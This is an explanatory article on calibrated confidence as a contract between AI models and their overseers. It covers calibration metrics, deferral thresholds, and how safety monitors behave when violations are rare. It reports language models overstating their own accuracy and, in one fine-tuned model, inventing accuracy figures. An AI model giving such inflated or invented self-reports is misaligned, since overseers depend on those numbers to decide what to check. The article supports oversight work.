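# Calibrated confidence as a contract between AI models and their overseers

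## What a reported confidence is, and who acts on it

Many AI systems return a number with each answer. A program that sorts a company's mail may label a letter "complaint" and attach 0.93, and a language model can answer a tax question and add that it is 80% sure. The number is the model's *confidence*, the probability that the answer is correct, as reported by the model or read by engineers from its internal values. People and programs act on this number without knowing whether the answer is right.

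How well an overseer can act on a reported confidence depends on what the number means. A model can be right nine times in ten and still report confidences that are consistently too high, or that don't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Statisticians have studied both faults since weather forecasters began giving percentage chances of rain, and most of their vocabulary applies unchanged to AI models.

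### Who uses the number

The simplest way to act on a reported confidence is a *deferral rule*, which uses the model's answer when confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger system. *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) applies one to a model that grades road-crash records by severity. When the rule withheld 144 of 718 test records for possible human review, the model's macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight) on the rest rose from 0.522 to 0.560. A rule can also rank cases by confidence without using a fixed threshold. In its routing tests on transactions from a commercial accounting platform, *Knowing What You Know* (2026) sent the 20% with the lowest confidence to human reviewers.

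A *monitor* is an automated check that scores a model's outputs or actions and raises an alarm above a threshold. Monitors can defer to people or a stronger model too. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small safety-screening model that decides a case alone when it is confident enough and hands over the rest. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar interfaces, it decided between 73% and 78% of the cases itself. A version trained without the calibration term did well on the cases it decided, but it decided far fewer, so people or the stronger model would have had to handle most of them.

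The *reviewer* is a person who sees the answer and its confidence and makes the final decision. This person has to interpret the number, and *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, warns against assuming that this will work, because a system's confidence score can be of little use for predicting its failures, and rules that require human oversight often rest on untested assumptions about what reviewers can do.

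### The number as a contract

Software engineers call this kind of reliance a contract. When one component of a program calls another, it depends on a stated property of the result and does not look at how the other component produced it. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compared the arrangement to hiring a courier in Paris. The client hands over a parcel of at most 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the parcel weighs 8 kg, the courier has no obligation to deliver it. In software, the client's obligation is called the *precondition* and the supplier's is called the *postcondition*. Meyer advised assigning each condition to one party and not checking it twice, because redundant checks add code that may itself contain errors.

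A deferral rule relies on a model as a client relies on a supplier. The postcondition is that the model's confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The precondition is that the cases resemble those on which someone verified this, with the same model and settings. If both hold, the rule's decision becomes easy. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, uses the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If the forecast is calibrated and the person has no other information, the best policy is to treat the forecast as if it were the true probability of rain, which requires no knowledge of meteorology.

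The analogy fails when it comes to detecting a breach, and this causes much of the subject's difficulty. A program can test an ordinary postcondition on every call, and one violation exposes a bug. No single case can violate a confidence of 95%, since the promise allows for one wrong answer in twenty. Brom (2026) argues in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that a probability supports claims about groups of decisions, not about any one of them. Detecting a breach therefore requires checking many of the model's answers against established correct ones, and by then the client has already acted on the model's answers.

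Anyone relying on a reported confidence first needs to know what "confidence" means. Brom examined two models that choose among options a program supplies, and found three different quantities under that name. Suppose a model puts 90% on "yes" for a yes-or-no question. One convention reports the top probability, 0.90. Another rescales it so that an even split counts as zero, which gives 0.80. The third uses entropy to measure how far the distribution is from uniform, and gives about 0.53. All three describe the same model state, but only 0.90 estimates how often such answers are right. With a threshold of 0.85, the answer would be accepted under the first convention and deferred under the other two.

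The wording of a request can matter as much. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) gave Jev, a commercial decision model, 1,000 small probability problems with known solutions. In one problem, the exact probability was 0.694. Jev returned 0.84 when the request asked about the event directly and 0.97 when it offered the event as one of two options. If deferring is treated as one-tenth as bad as a wrong answer, 0.84 leads to deferral and 0.97 to an answer. Across all the problems, switching between the two kinds of request changed the action in 32.8% of cases. Chen and Li use "probability contract" for a specification that ties each reported number to its event, its evidence and the way a program reads it from the output. Such a contract is a minimum requirement and doesn't ensure accuracy, since both of Jev's numbers referred to the right event but were too high.

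### Calibration

*Calibration* is the agreement between reported confidence and frequency. Write $C$ for the confidence a model reports on a randomly drawn case. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it reports,

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid C = v) = v.$$

Suppose an insurer's AI assistant handles 10,000 claims a week, recommending a decision on each and reporting its confidence. The insurer samples 1,000 claims, asks experienced adjusters to determine the right decision on each, and sorts the claims by reported confidence.

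| Reported confidence | Claims | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 10 points |
| All | 1,000 | 815 | 81.5% | |

The assistant is right on 81.5% of claims, and its average confidence is 87%. It is overconfident at every level. The usual summary of such a table is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the cases:

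$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.055.$$

A gap of five and a half points matters at full volume, when the assistant reports 95% on about 6,000 claims a week. An insurer who trusts that figure expects 300 wrong decisions among them and gets 600. In *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) give two main reasons to want calibration. One is that it lets the people who rely on a forecast estimate their losses in advance, as the insurer here tries to do. The other is that the forecast comes true for the cases it covers.

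Calibration is separate from competence. In the crash study, correcting the model's confidence cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.033 without changing any predicted label. Calibration also does not determine a single true probability for each case. The 300 claims at 80% might consist of 200 motor claims, of which the assistant gets 180 right, and 100 flood claims, of which it gets 45 right. Reporting 75% on all of them would be calibrated, and so would reporting 90% on the motor claims and 45% on the flood claims. But if most of next month's claims were for floods, 75% would be far too high.

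ECE has its own defects. Most models report many distinct values, so the analyst has to pool neighbouring ones into bins, and the result depends on the bins. Gopalan and Hu give a small example. Suppose an assistant makes two equally common kinds of claim, always gets the first right and the second wrong, and reports 50% confidence on both. The ECE is zero. If the assistant instead reports 51% on the first kind and 49% on the second, its reports are barely different and, if anything, better, yet the ECE jumps to 0.49. Pooling everything between 45% and 55% into one bin brings it back to zero. Small samples also add noise, and Brom notes that the estimate is biased upwards when there are few cases per bin. In the insurer's sample, the gap at 95% is too large for chance to explain easily, while the gap at 60%, which rests on 100 claims, is only about twice its standard error.

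### Discrimination

Suppose the insurer replaces the assistant's numbers with 81.5% for every claim. Exactly 81.5% of the answers are right, so the ECE is zero and the promise literally holds.

The constant number is also useless for choosing which claims to recheck. If the adjusters have time to recheck 1,000 claims a week, they can use the original numbers to pick claims at 60%, half of which are wrong, and catch 500 errors. With the constant number, they can only pick at random and catch about 185.

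The constant number lacks *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its scale. The standard measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing (*Know When You're Wrong*, 2026).

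For the insurer's sample there are 815 right and 185 wrong answers, which makes 150,775 pairs. The right answer has the higher number in 78,750 of them, and 51,775 are ties:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{78{,}750 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 51{,}775}{150{,}775} \approx 0.69.$$

Reporting the constant number gives an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair is a tie. If this assistant reported 30%, 20% and 10% instead of 95%, 80% and 60%, its AUROC would stay at 0.69, because AUROC depends only on the order of the reported confidences, but its ECE would rise to 0.565.

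In real models, good discrimination and good calibration don't always occur together. Brom measured AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96 for the two decision models, so their confidence does distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Know When You're Wrong* found strong discrimination in several open-weight language models whose ECE was nonetheless high. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Three ways of obtaining a confidence had nearly equal ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043, but one based on behavioural consensus discriminated more than twice as well as the model's stated confidence. The pooled comparison used somewhat different questions for each signal, so the factor of two is rough. Still, anyone comparing the three by ECE alone would have missed the difference in discrimination.

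### The Brier score and truthful reports

The *Brier score* responds to both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between the reported confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the score's main attraction is that it gives the assistant an incentive to report honestly. Suppose the assistant's own estimate for a claim is 75%. If it reports 75%, its expected penalty is $0.75 \times 0.25^2 + 0.25 \times 0.75^2 = 0.1875$. If it exaggerates to 95%, the expected penalty rises to $0.75 \times 0.05^2 + 0.25 \times 0.95^2 = 0.2275$. In general, with a true estimate $q$ and a report $r$, the expected penalty is $q(1-q) + (r-q)^2$. The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when $r = q$, so the assistant minimizes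 its expected penalty only by reporting its true estimate.

A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a reward rule as proper if no other report gives a higher expected reward than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. The Brier score with a minus sign is such a reward. Even reasonable-looking scores can be improper. If the penalty were the distance between report and outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster who believed 75% would do best by reporting 100%, with an expected penalty of 0.25 instead of 0.375 for reporting 75%.

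The insurer's assistant has a Brier score of 0.1385. Because the table has only three levels, that figure splits exactly into three parts:

$$0.1385 = 0.150775 + 0.00325 - 0.015525.$$

The first part is the score of the constant 81.5% report, and it depends only on how often the assistant is right. Miscalibration adds 0.00325 and discrimination subtracts 0.015525, so the overconfident assistant scores better than the perfectly calibrated constant report. A good Brier score is therefore not proof of good calibration.

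*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a confidence with each answer. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, where lower is better. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing among four options and reporting 25% every time. Scores worse than that baseline are clearly poor, but the order among the better models is harder to interpret because accuracy, calibration and discrimination all affect it. *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) report ECE, Brier score and AUROC side by side, which is safer than relying on the Brier score alone.

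### Where these measures come from

Brier wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) for the United States Weather Bureau, where forecasters had learned to shade their forecasts to suit the scoring system. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this. The original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern score. Brier already warned that forecasts can match observed frequencies without being useful, and that the most useful forecasts are probabilities near 0 or 1.

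Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) considers a forecaster who gives a probability each day, learns the outcome, and always obeys the laws of probability. It proves that such a forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. Dawid saw this as an embarrassment for the theory of rational belief. It also means that a forecaster's own assurance of being calibrated is no evidence of calibration, so people who rely on the forecaster can check only by comparing the forecasts with outcomes.

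*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) drew wide attention to calibration in neural networks. It compared a small image classifier designed in 1998 with a then-current 110-layer network. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Later models are not all overconfident. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on two of them. Newer models have since replaced both, and anyone setting a confidence threshold for a newer model has to measure that model's calibration error.

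## What a deferral rule or a monitor needs the number to mean

A deferral rule needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on what wrong answers and reviews cost. Suppose a wrong decision on a claim costs the insurer 50 on average, and a review by an adjuster costs 5. Adjusters make mistakes too, on 2% of the claims they review. If the assistant's answer is right with probability $p$, using it costs $50(1-p)$ on average. Passing the claim to an adjuster costs $5 + 0.02 \times 50 = 6$, whatever $p$ is. The assistant should therefore act when

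$$50(1-p) \le 6, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge 0.88.$$

In general, if a wrong answer costs $w$, a review costs $r$ and reviewers err at rate $e$, the threshold is $1 - r/w - e$. The adjusters' mistakes lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.88 because they make deferring less attractive. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that with a perfectly calibrated model and error-free reviewers, $1 - r/w$ is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost.

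Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on classifiers that may decline to answer. In the usual version, an error costs 1, declining costs $c$, and the classifier answers when its top probability exceeds $1-c$. For the insurer, $c$ is 6/50, or 0.12. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, notes that with two classes $c$ has to be below 0.5, since a random guess has an expected cost of 0.5. The cost of declining can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If adjusters got 10% of flood claims wrong, deferring a flood claim would cost 10, and the threshold for those claims would drop to 0.80.

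At the insurer's full volume of 10,000 claims a week, the options look like this:

| Reported confidence | Claims per week | Share right | Cost of acting, per claim | Cost of deferring, per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,000 | 90% | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| 80% | 3,000 | 75% | 12.50 | 6.00 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 50% | 25.00 | 6.00 |

With a threshold of 0.88, the assistant handles the 6,000 claims to which it assigns 95% confidence and defers the rest. It handles 60% of claims without deferring (its *answer rate*) and gets 10% of those wrong (its *selective risk*). The weekly cost is 54,000, compared with 60,000 for reviewing every claim and 92,500 for reviewing none.

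### When miscalibration costs money

The survey on the reject option warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are only estimates. The assistant's scores are estimates, and they are too high at all three levels, but the insurer's rule still makes the best decision at each one. At the top level, the reported confidence and the share of right answers are both above 0.88, and at the other two levels both are below it, so correcting the scores would not change how any claim is handled.

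This is because the rule only uses the side of the threshold on which a number falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates it with a threshold of 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, turn the observation into an exact formula. Write $c(v)$ for the share of right answers among those reported at confidence $v$, and $t^*$ for the threshold that follows from the costs. For a rule like the insurer's, the loss from miscalibration, per case reported at $v$, is

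$$w\,|c(v) - t^*| \ \text{ if } v \text{ and } c(v) \text{ lie on opposite sides of } t^*, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A change in costs can expose an error that was harmless before. Suppose the insurer finds a way to review claims for 3 instead of 5. Deferring now costs 4, and the threshold rises to 0.92. The assistant still acts on the claims at 95%, but its true accuracy on them, 90%, is now below the threshold. Acting on each of these claims costs the insurer $50 \times 0.02 = 1$ more than deferring would, or 6,000 a week, although the model is as miscalibrated as before.

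Even when miscalibration changes no decision, it can mislead the insurer about its costs. When each review costs 5, an insurer who trusts the 95% expects to pay 15,000 a week for wrong answers and 39,000 in total. The actual total is 54,000. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) separates two benefits of perfect calibration, "no regrets" (no other way of using the forecasts would have done better) and "no surprises" (the loss is the one the forecasts predicted). Here the insurer has no regrets about individual claims, but it pays 15,000 a week more than it expected. That could still lead to a bad decision about whether to buy the assistant. If running the assistant costs 10,000 a week, the insurer would buy it expecting to save 21,000 on claims, but would save only 6,000.

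If the rule does make wrong decisions, the insurer can either correct the confidence numbers or keep them and move the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that both repairs give identical decisions as long as the share of right answers never falls as confidence rises. But moving the threshold requires the same labelled data and helps only the user whose threshold moved.

Neither repair recovers money lost because the model gives different cases the same number. Suppose, as before, that the claims at 80% are a mixture of motor claims (90% right) and flood claims (45% right). The rule defers them all. Acting on the 2,000 motor claims would cost 5 each instead of 6 and save 2,000 a week, but the rule can't distinguish them from the flood claims by confidence. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this variation in accuracy at the same confidence *grouping loss*. They derive upper and lower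 bounds on its cost, so a developer can judge whether retraining is worth the expense or recalibration already captures most of the gain.

### Which guarantee is enough

An insurer with one known threshold $t$ doesn't need calibration at every reported value. It can manage with a weaker promise, that the averages match on each side of $t$:

$$E[C \mid C \ge t] = P(\text{correct} \mid C \ge t), \qquad E[C \mid C < t] = P(\text{correct} \mid C < t).$$

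The assistant fails this test at a threshold of 0.88. Above the threshold, it reports 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Below the threshold, its confidence averages 75% and 68.75% of its answers are right. If the assistant passed, the insurer could predict its weekly bill.

*Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced the corresponding condition for forecasts that give a whole probability distribution over a quantity, such as the number of days a patient will stay in hospital. *Threshold calibration* applies to every group of patients defined by a number of days and a probability, such as those given at most a 40% chance of leaving within three days. Within each group, actual stays must fall below the forecast's 10% point a tenth of the time, below its median half of the time, and so on. Sahoo and colleagues prove that this is exactly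 what a hospital needs to predict the average loss of any rule that compares such a probability with a cutoff. A forecaster calibrated only on average over all patients underestimated the loss at some thresholds and overestimated it at others.

*Decision calibration* extends the idea to any set of decisions. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, start from a company that sells predictions of skin disease to many clinics, each with its own treatments and costs. Let $\ell$ be a clinic's loss function, $\delta$ a rule that turns forecasts into actions, $Y$ the true outcome and $\hat{Y}$ an outcome drawn from the forecast $\hat{p}(X)$. The forecaster is decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if

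$$E[\ell(\hat{Y}, \delta(\hat{p}(X)))] = E[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat{p}(X)))]$$

for every $\ell$ in the set and every $\delta$ that would be the best response to the forecasts under some loss function in the set. The left side is the loss a clinic can compute in advance, and the right side is the loss it will incur. When they agree, the clinic knows its average loss beforehand and can't do better by switching to a rule designed for someone else's costs. The company can publish the set of loss functions it has checked, and each clinic can look up whether its own is included.

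The definition also shows which users ordinary calibration is enough for. Suppose each user either accepts the model's top answer or declines it, and loses 1 for a wrong answer and some fixed amount between 0 and 1 for declining. Zhao and colleagues prove that a forecaster is decision calibrated for all such users if and only if its top confidence is calibrated in the ordinary sense. If the two averages above match at every threshold, subtracting the condition at one threshold from the condition at the next isolates a single reported value, so the confidence must be right there too. A company that sells one model to many users with unknown losses therefore needs full calibration of the confidence, provided those users only choose between acting and deferring. Clinics that choose among several treatments need more, because their losses depend on which disease the patient has. Calibrating the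 entire distribution for every possible decision takes an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of classes, but Zhao and colleagues show that a polynomial amount is enough when the number of actions is bounded.

Finite data can't guarantee perfect calibration, so users also need to know how much they can lose when calibration is slightly off. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, define the loss for one fixed decision as the extra payoff the user would have received by acting on the frequency observed for each forecast instead of the forecast itself. Their *calibration decision loss* is the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. In their example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days, when it rains 20% of the time, and a 60% chance on the other half, when it rains 80% of the time. The expected calibration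 error is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, though other users of the same forecasts do lose. Hu and Wu prove that the calibration decision loss always lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error.

Users of the same model can lose very different amounts from its miscalibration. Among companies with the insurer's claims that pay 50 for a wrong answer, those with a threshold of 0.88 lose nothing. The company that loses the most has a deferral cost just above 2.5, which puts its threshold just below 0.95. It wrongly acts on all 6,000 claims in the top group and loses almost 15,000 a week.

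Calibration decision loss has a practical defect. Gopalan and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate it from a finite sample when a model may report any value between 0 and 1, and the same holds for the expected calibration error. The difficulty comes from comparing the user with every conceivable way of remapping the numbers, however erratic. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, observe that no one would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. They restrict the comparison to remappings that preserve order, and propose the *cutoff calibration error*:

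$$\sup_{I} \big|\,E[(Y - C)\,\mathbf{1}\{C \in I\}]\,\big|,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $I$ runs over all intervals of confidence. An analyst can estimate this quantity reliably from data. With costs scaled so that no single decision loses more than 1, twice its value bounds what any threshold user could gain from an order-preserving correction. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes a rank-based measure with the same two virtues.

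*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) derives the threshold that minimizes the worst possible regret when the user of a partly calibrated model knows only a limit on the largest gap between confidence and frequency. The insurer's largest gap is 10 points, less than the 12 points between its threshold and certainty, so it should keep its threshold at 0.88. If the limit were 15 points, it should raise the threshold to 0.91.

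In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) consider the more general case where a forecaster passes some calibration tests and may fail any others. They look for the decision rule with the best guaranteed payoff across every situation consistent with the tests passed. Suppose those tests include one for each action, which compares the average forecast with the average outcome over the cases that lead to that action. The best rule is then to trust the forecast. The insurer needs two such tests, one on each side of 0.88. Passing further tests never changes the best rule, and a single forecaster can pass the tests of several users at once.

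The result is about worst cases. Suppose there were 6,000 claims above the threshold. On 3,000 of them the model was 90% confident and right 86% of the time, and on the other 3,000 it was 94% confident and right 98% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy would both be 92%, so the model would pass the test on that side of the threshold, yet deferring the 3,000 claims at 90% would save 1 on each. With a fully calibrated model, deferring those claims would lose 1 on each, and an insurer who knows only the averages can't tell the two models apart.

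Cruder calibration tests can force a more cautious rule. If a forecaster is calibrated only on average within broad bins, Kiyani and colleagues show that the user should treat every forecast in a bin as the bin's average. Suppose the insurer corrected the assistant's numbers so that only the average over all claims above 70% was right. That average is 85%, below the 88% threshold, so the insurer would have to defer everything and pay 60,000 a week instead of 54,000. Tests on bicycle rentals and house prices used a different partial guarantee, which standard training provides automatically. The cautious rule did slightly worse than trusting the forecast under normal conditions (a utility of 0.463 against 0.474 for bicycles) and better under the shift that most harms users who trust the forecast (0.412 against 0.393). The theory assumes that users care only about average payoff and have a finite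 number of actions.

### Leaving the decision to the model

In these cases, a program outside the model applies the threshold. But many AI agents decide for themselves whether to go ahead or ask a person, so the model has to weigh the downsides of each choice as well as estimate its chance of being right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on predicting recorded outcomes and human judgments, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled or a lender approved a loan. Each model received a hint with a known accuracy, made a prediction, and then chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. When the instructions mentioned no costs, the threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, from the same family. Two other models escalated so often that their fitted thresholds exceeded 100%.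 Neither size nor architecture predicted the result. If such models handled the insurer's claims and switched sharply at their thresholds, one at 53% would act on everything reported at 80% or more, which would cost 73,500 a week. One at 91% would defer everything, which would cost 60,000.

The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the correct confidence threshold for answering. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, made the right choice in 62.0% of cases without this statement and 63.9% with it. Extended reasoning without the statement gave 61.9%, but the two together gave 78.8%. GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7% to 75.8% with the statement alone, and to 87.1% with extended reasoning as well. The runs with extended reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

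Fine-tuning worked better still. After training on worked examples that extracted the accuracy from the hint and computed the expected cost, the Qwen model chose correctly in every test except one exact tie. The tests included a dataset it had not seen in training. When the researchers removed the hint, its score fell to about 84%, and it invented accuracy figures for the calculation. The training had taught it to compare costs, which is a separate skill from estimating its own accuracy. Across all eight models, 66% of the self-estimates were too high.

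Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to stated penalties. The models they tested scored 1 point for a right answer, lost a stated penalty for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models hardly changed how often they abstained, even when explicitly told to base the choice on their confidence. Every model scored higher when an external rule decided whether to abstain by applying the correct threshold to the model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.537 to −0.087 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

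A program can compare two numbers without error, so it makes sense to keep the comparison outside the model, but this does not correct the model's stated confidence. At the high penalties in this test, the threshold is above 0.90, and all ten models scored below zero even with the correct rule. A model that never answered would have scored zero. The stated confidences were far too high on these questions, so too many wrong answers cleared the threshold.

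### When the chance of error is the wrong quantity

Chow's rule assumes that the user knows what deferring costs. The insurer pays 6 for every deferred claim, so the assistant's chance of being right is enough to decide whether to defer. That chance is no longer enough when a review helps more on some claims than on others and the confidence doesn't show which.

If a wrong decision costs the insurer 50 and an adjuster's review costs 5, two claims on which the assistant has an 80% chance of being right each have an expected cost of 10 if it acts. The first depends on a photograph that an adjuster misreads only 1% of the time, so deferring it has an expected cost of 5.5. The second lacks a document that nobody can obtain, and adjusters get such claims wrong 30% of the time, so deferring it has an expected cost of 20. The insurer should defer the first claim and act on the second, but no threshold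 on confidence can do both. Deferring lowers the expected cost when the assistant's chance of error exceeds the adjuster's by more than 5/50, or 10 percentage points.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, study this problem in AI agents that carry out tasks over many steps. At a given state $h$ of a task, let $Q_a(h)$ be the expected payoff of taking action $a$, with all costs deducted. For an intervention $i$, such as handing the task to a stronger model, $Q_i(h)$ is its *intervention value*, and its advantage is

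$$\tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h).$$

The probability that the agent will fail describes only what happens if it continues. Two states can have the same failure probability even though a handoff would prevent failure in only one of them. Recalibration can't separate these states, because a strictly increasing correction preserves the order of the scores. Any threshold on the corrected score therefore has an equivalent threshold on the original.

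Ordinary logs record only the outcome of the action taken, so they can't be used to calculate intervention values. Zhang and colleagues therefore used simulated environments that they could replay. They returned an agent to a chosen point in its task, checked that the replay matched the original run step by step, and then tried each option from there: continue, hand over or quit. The main tests used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, with two small open-weight models as agents and an expert planner to take over. Success added 1 point, failure subtracted 1, quitting added nothing, and handoffs and steps each subtracted a small amount. *Regret* is the difference in score between the best option and the one chosen.

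The central experiment kept the inputs, the type of predictor and the procedure for choosing thresholds the same, and changed only what the predictor learned to predict:

| Training label | Average regret over 26 runs |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 |
| Payoff of continuing | 0.451 |
| Payoff of handing over minus payoff of continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 |
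| Payoff of handing over | 0.094 |

Learning about the intervention removed most of the loss. Using the payoff difference did slightly worse than using the payoff of handing over, probably because the difference alone doesn't show when both options are bad and the agent should quit. In a second set of runs, with decision points spread through the task, the loss dropped similarly, from 0.295 to 0.098.

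On data pooled across the runs, a standard correction cut the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. Where the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and these two kinds of cases were mixed together all along the scale.

The researchers also ran a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 in place of the perfect expert. A controller that triggered on predicted failure handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. The second controller's average payoff was 0.166 higher (95% interval 0.153 to 0.176), but the gain could have come from better handoffs, better decisions to quit, or both. Its average payoff was only 0.020, barely more than the −0.010 for quitting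 every task after one step.

The gains depend heavily on the setting. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169. The improvements were small on two reasoning benchmarks where the intervention had the same model check its answer. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several documents), though the interval for the HotpotQA improvement includes zero. In a related comparison, replacing the self-check with one that always gave the right answer raised the gain on GSM8K from 0.028 to 0.127 but barely changed it on HotpotQA. This suggests that the self-check on GSM8K was too weak for choosing when to use it to help much, while on HotpotQA the chance of failure already provided most of the information. In another variant, where the expert took only two or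 three steps and then stopped, any single label about the intervention did worse on average than the failure label, and only a predictor of both payoffs did better.

The insurer needs to know whether the benefit of a review varies among claims with the same confidence. If adjusters err on about 2% of these claims, whatever their kind, a calibrated confidence is enough. If adjusters err more on some kinds of claim, the insurer also needs their error rate for each kind, which it can estimate by having them decide a sample of claims and later establishing the correct outcomes. If reviewers see the assistant's answer before deciding, the insurer also has to consider what they already know.

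### What a monitor must promise

A monitor usually looks for rare events. Suppose a classifier, or a language model acting as a judge, screens 10,000 of the assistant's letters to customers, and 10 of them disclose someone else's medical details. The monitor detects 90% of these violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless letters. It then raises 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, and the share of alarms that are real is

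$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 9{,}990} = \frac{9}{108.9} \approx 8\%.$$

On a test set in which half the letters are violations, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Its detection and false-alarm rates do not change between the two cases, only the frequency of violations does. If a developer calibrates the monitor's scores on a balanced test set, the resulting probabilities will therefore be far too high for ordinary traffic.

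An alarm that is real 8% of the time may still be worth checking. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, a review that costs 5 is worthwhile when the probability of a violation times the harm the review would prevent exceeds 5. At 8%, the harm must be above about 60. If an undetected disclosure costs 1,000, the insurer should check every letter with a violation probability above 0.5%. The monitor's probabilities then have to be accurate around 0.5%, and an analyst who pools everything from 0% to 10% into one bin would miss errors there.

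The number of reviewers often determines the threshold before any cost calculation does. If an insurer's staff can check 110 letters in every 10,000, the insurer needs to know what share of violations will be among the 110 with the highest scores. This is detection at a fixed review load, and measures of overall discrimination such as AUROC are a poor guide to it. A monitor that only outputs "alarm" or "no alarm", with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, has an AUROC of 0.945. Another with 99% detection and 10% false alarms has the same AUROC but raises about 1,009 alarms. Staff who could check only 110 of those, chosen at random, would find about one violation, compared with nine from the first monitor.

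With a fixed load, only the order of the scores matters. As soon as someone uses the scores to weigh costs or to decide how many reviewers to hire, the values at the top of the scale must be accurate too. The expected calibration error can hide a failure there almost completely. Suppose the monitor reports 90% on each of its 109 alarms, of which 8% are real, and an accurate 0.01% on all other letters. Its numbers are wrong by 82 points exactly where people act on them. But alarms make up only 1.09% of the letters, so the calibration error is

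$$0.0109 \times 0.82 \approx 0.009,$$

which would look excellent in most reports.

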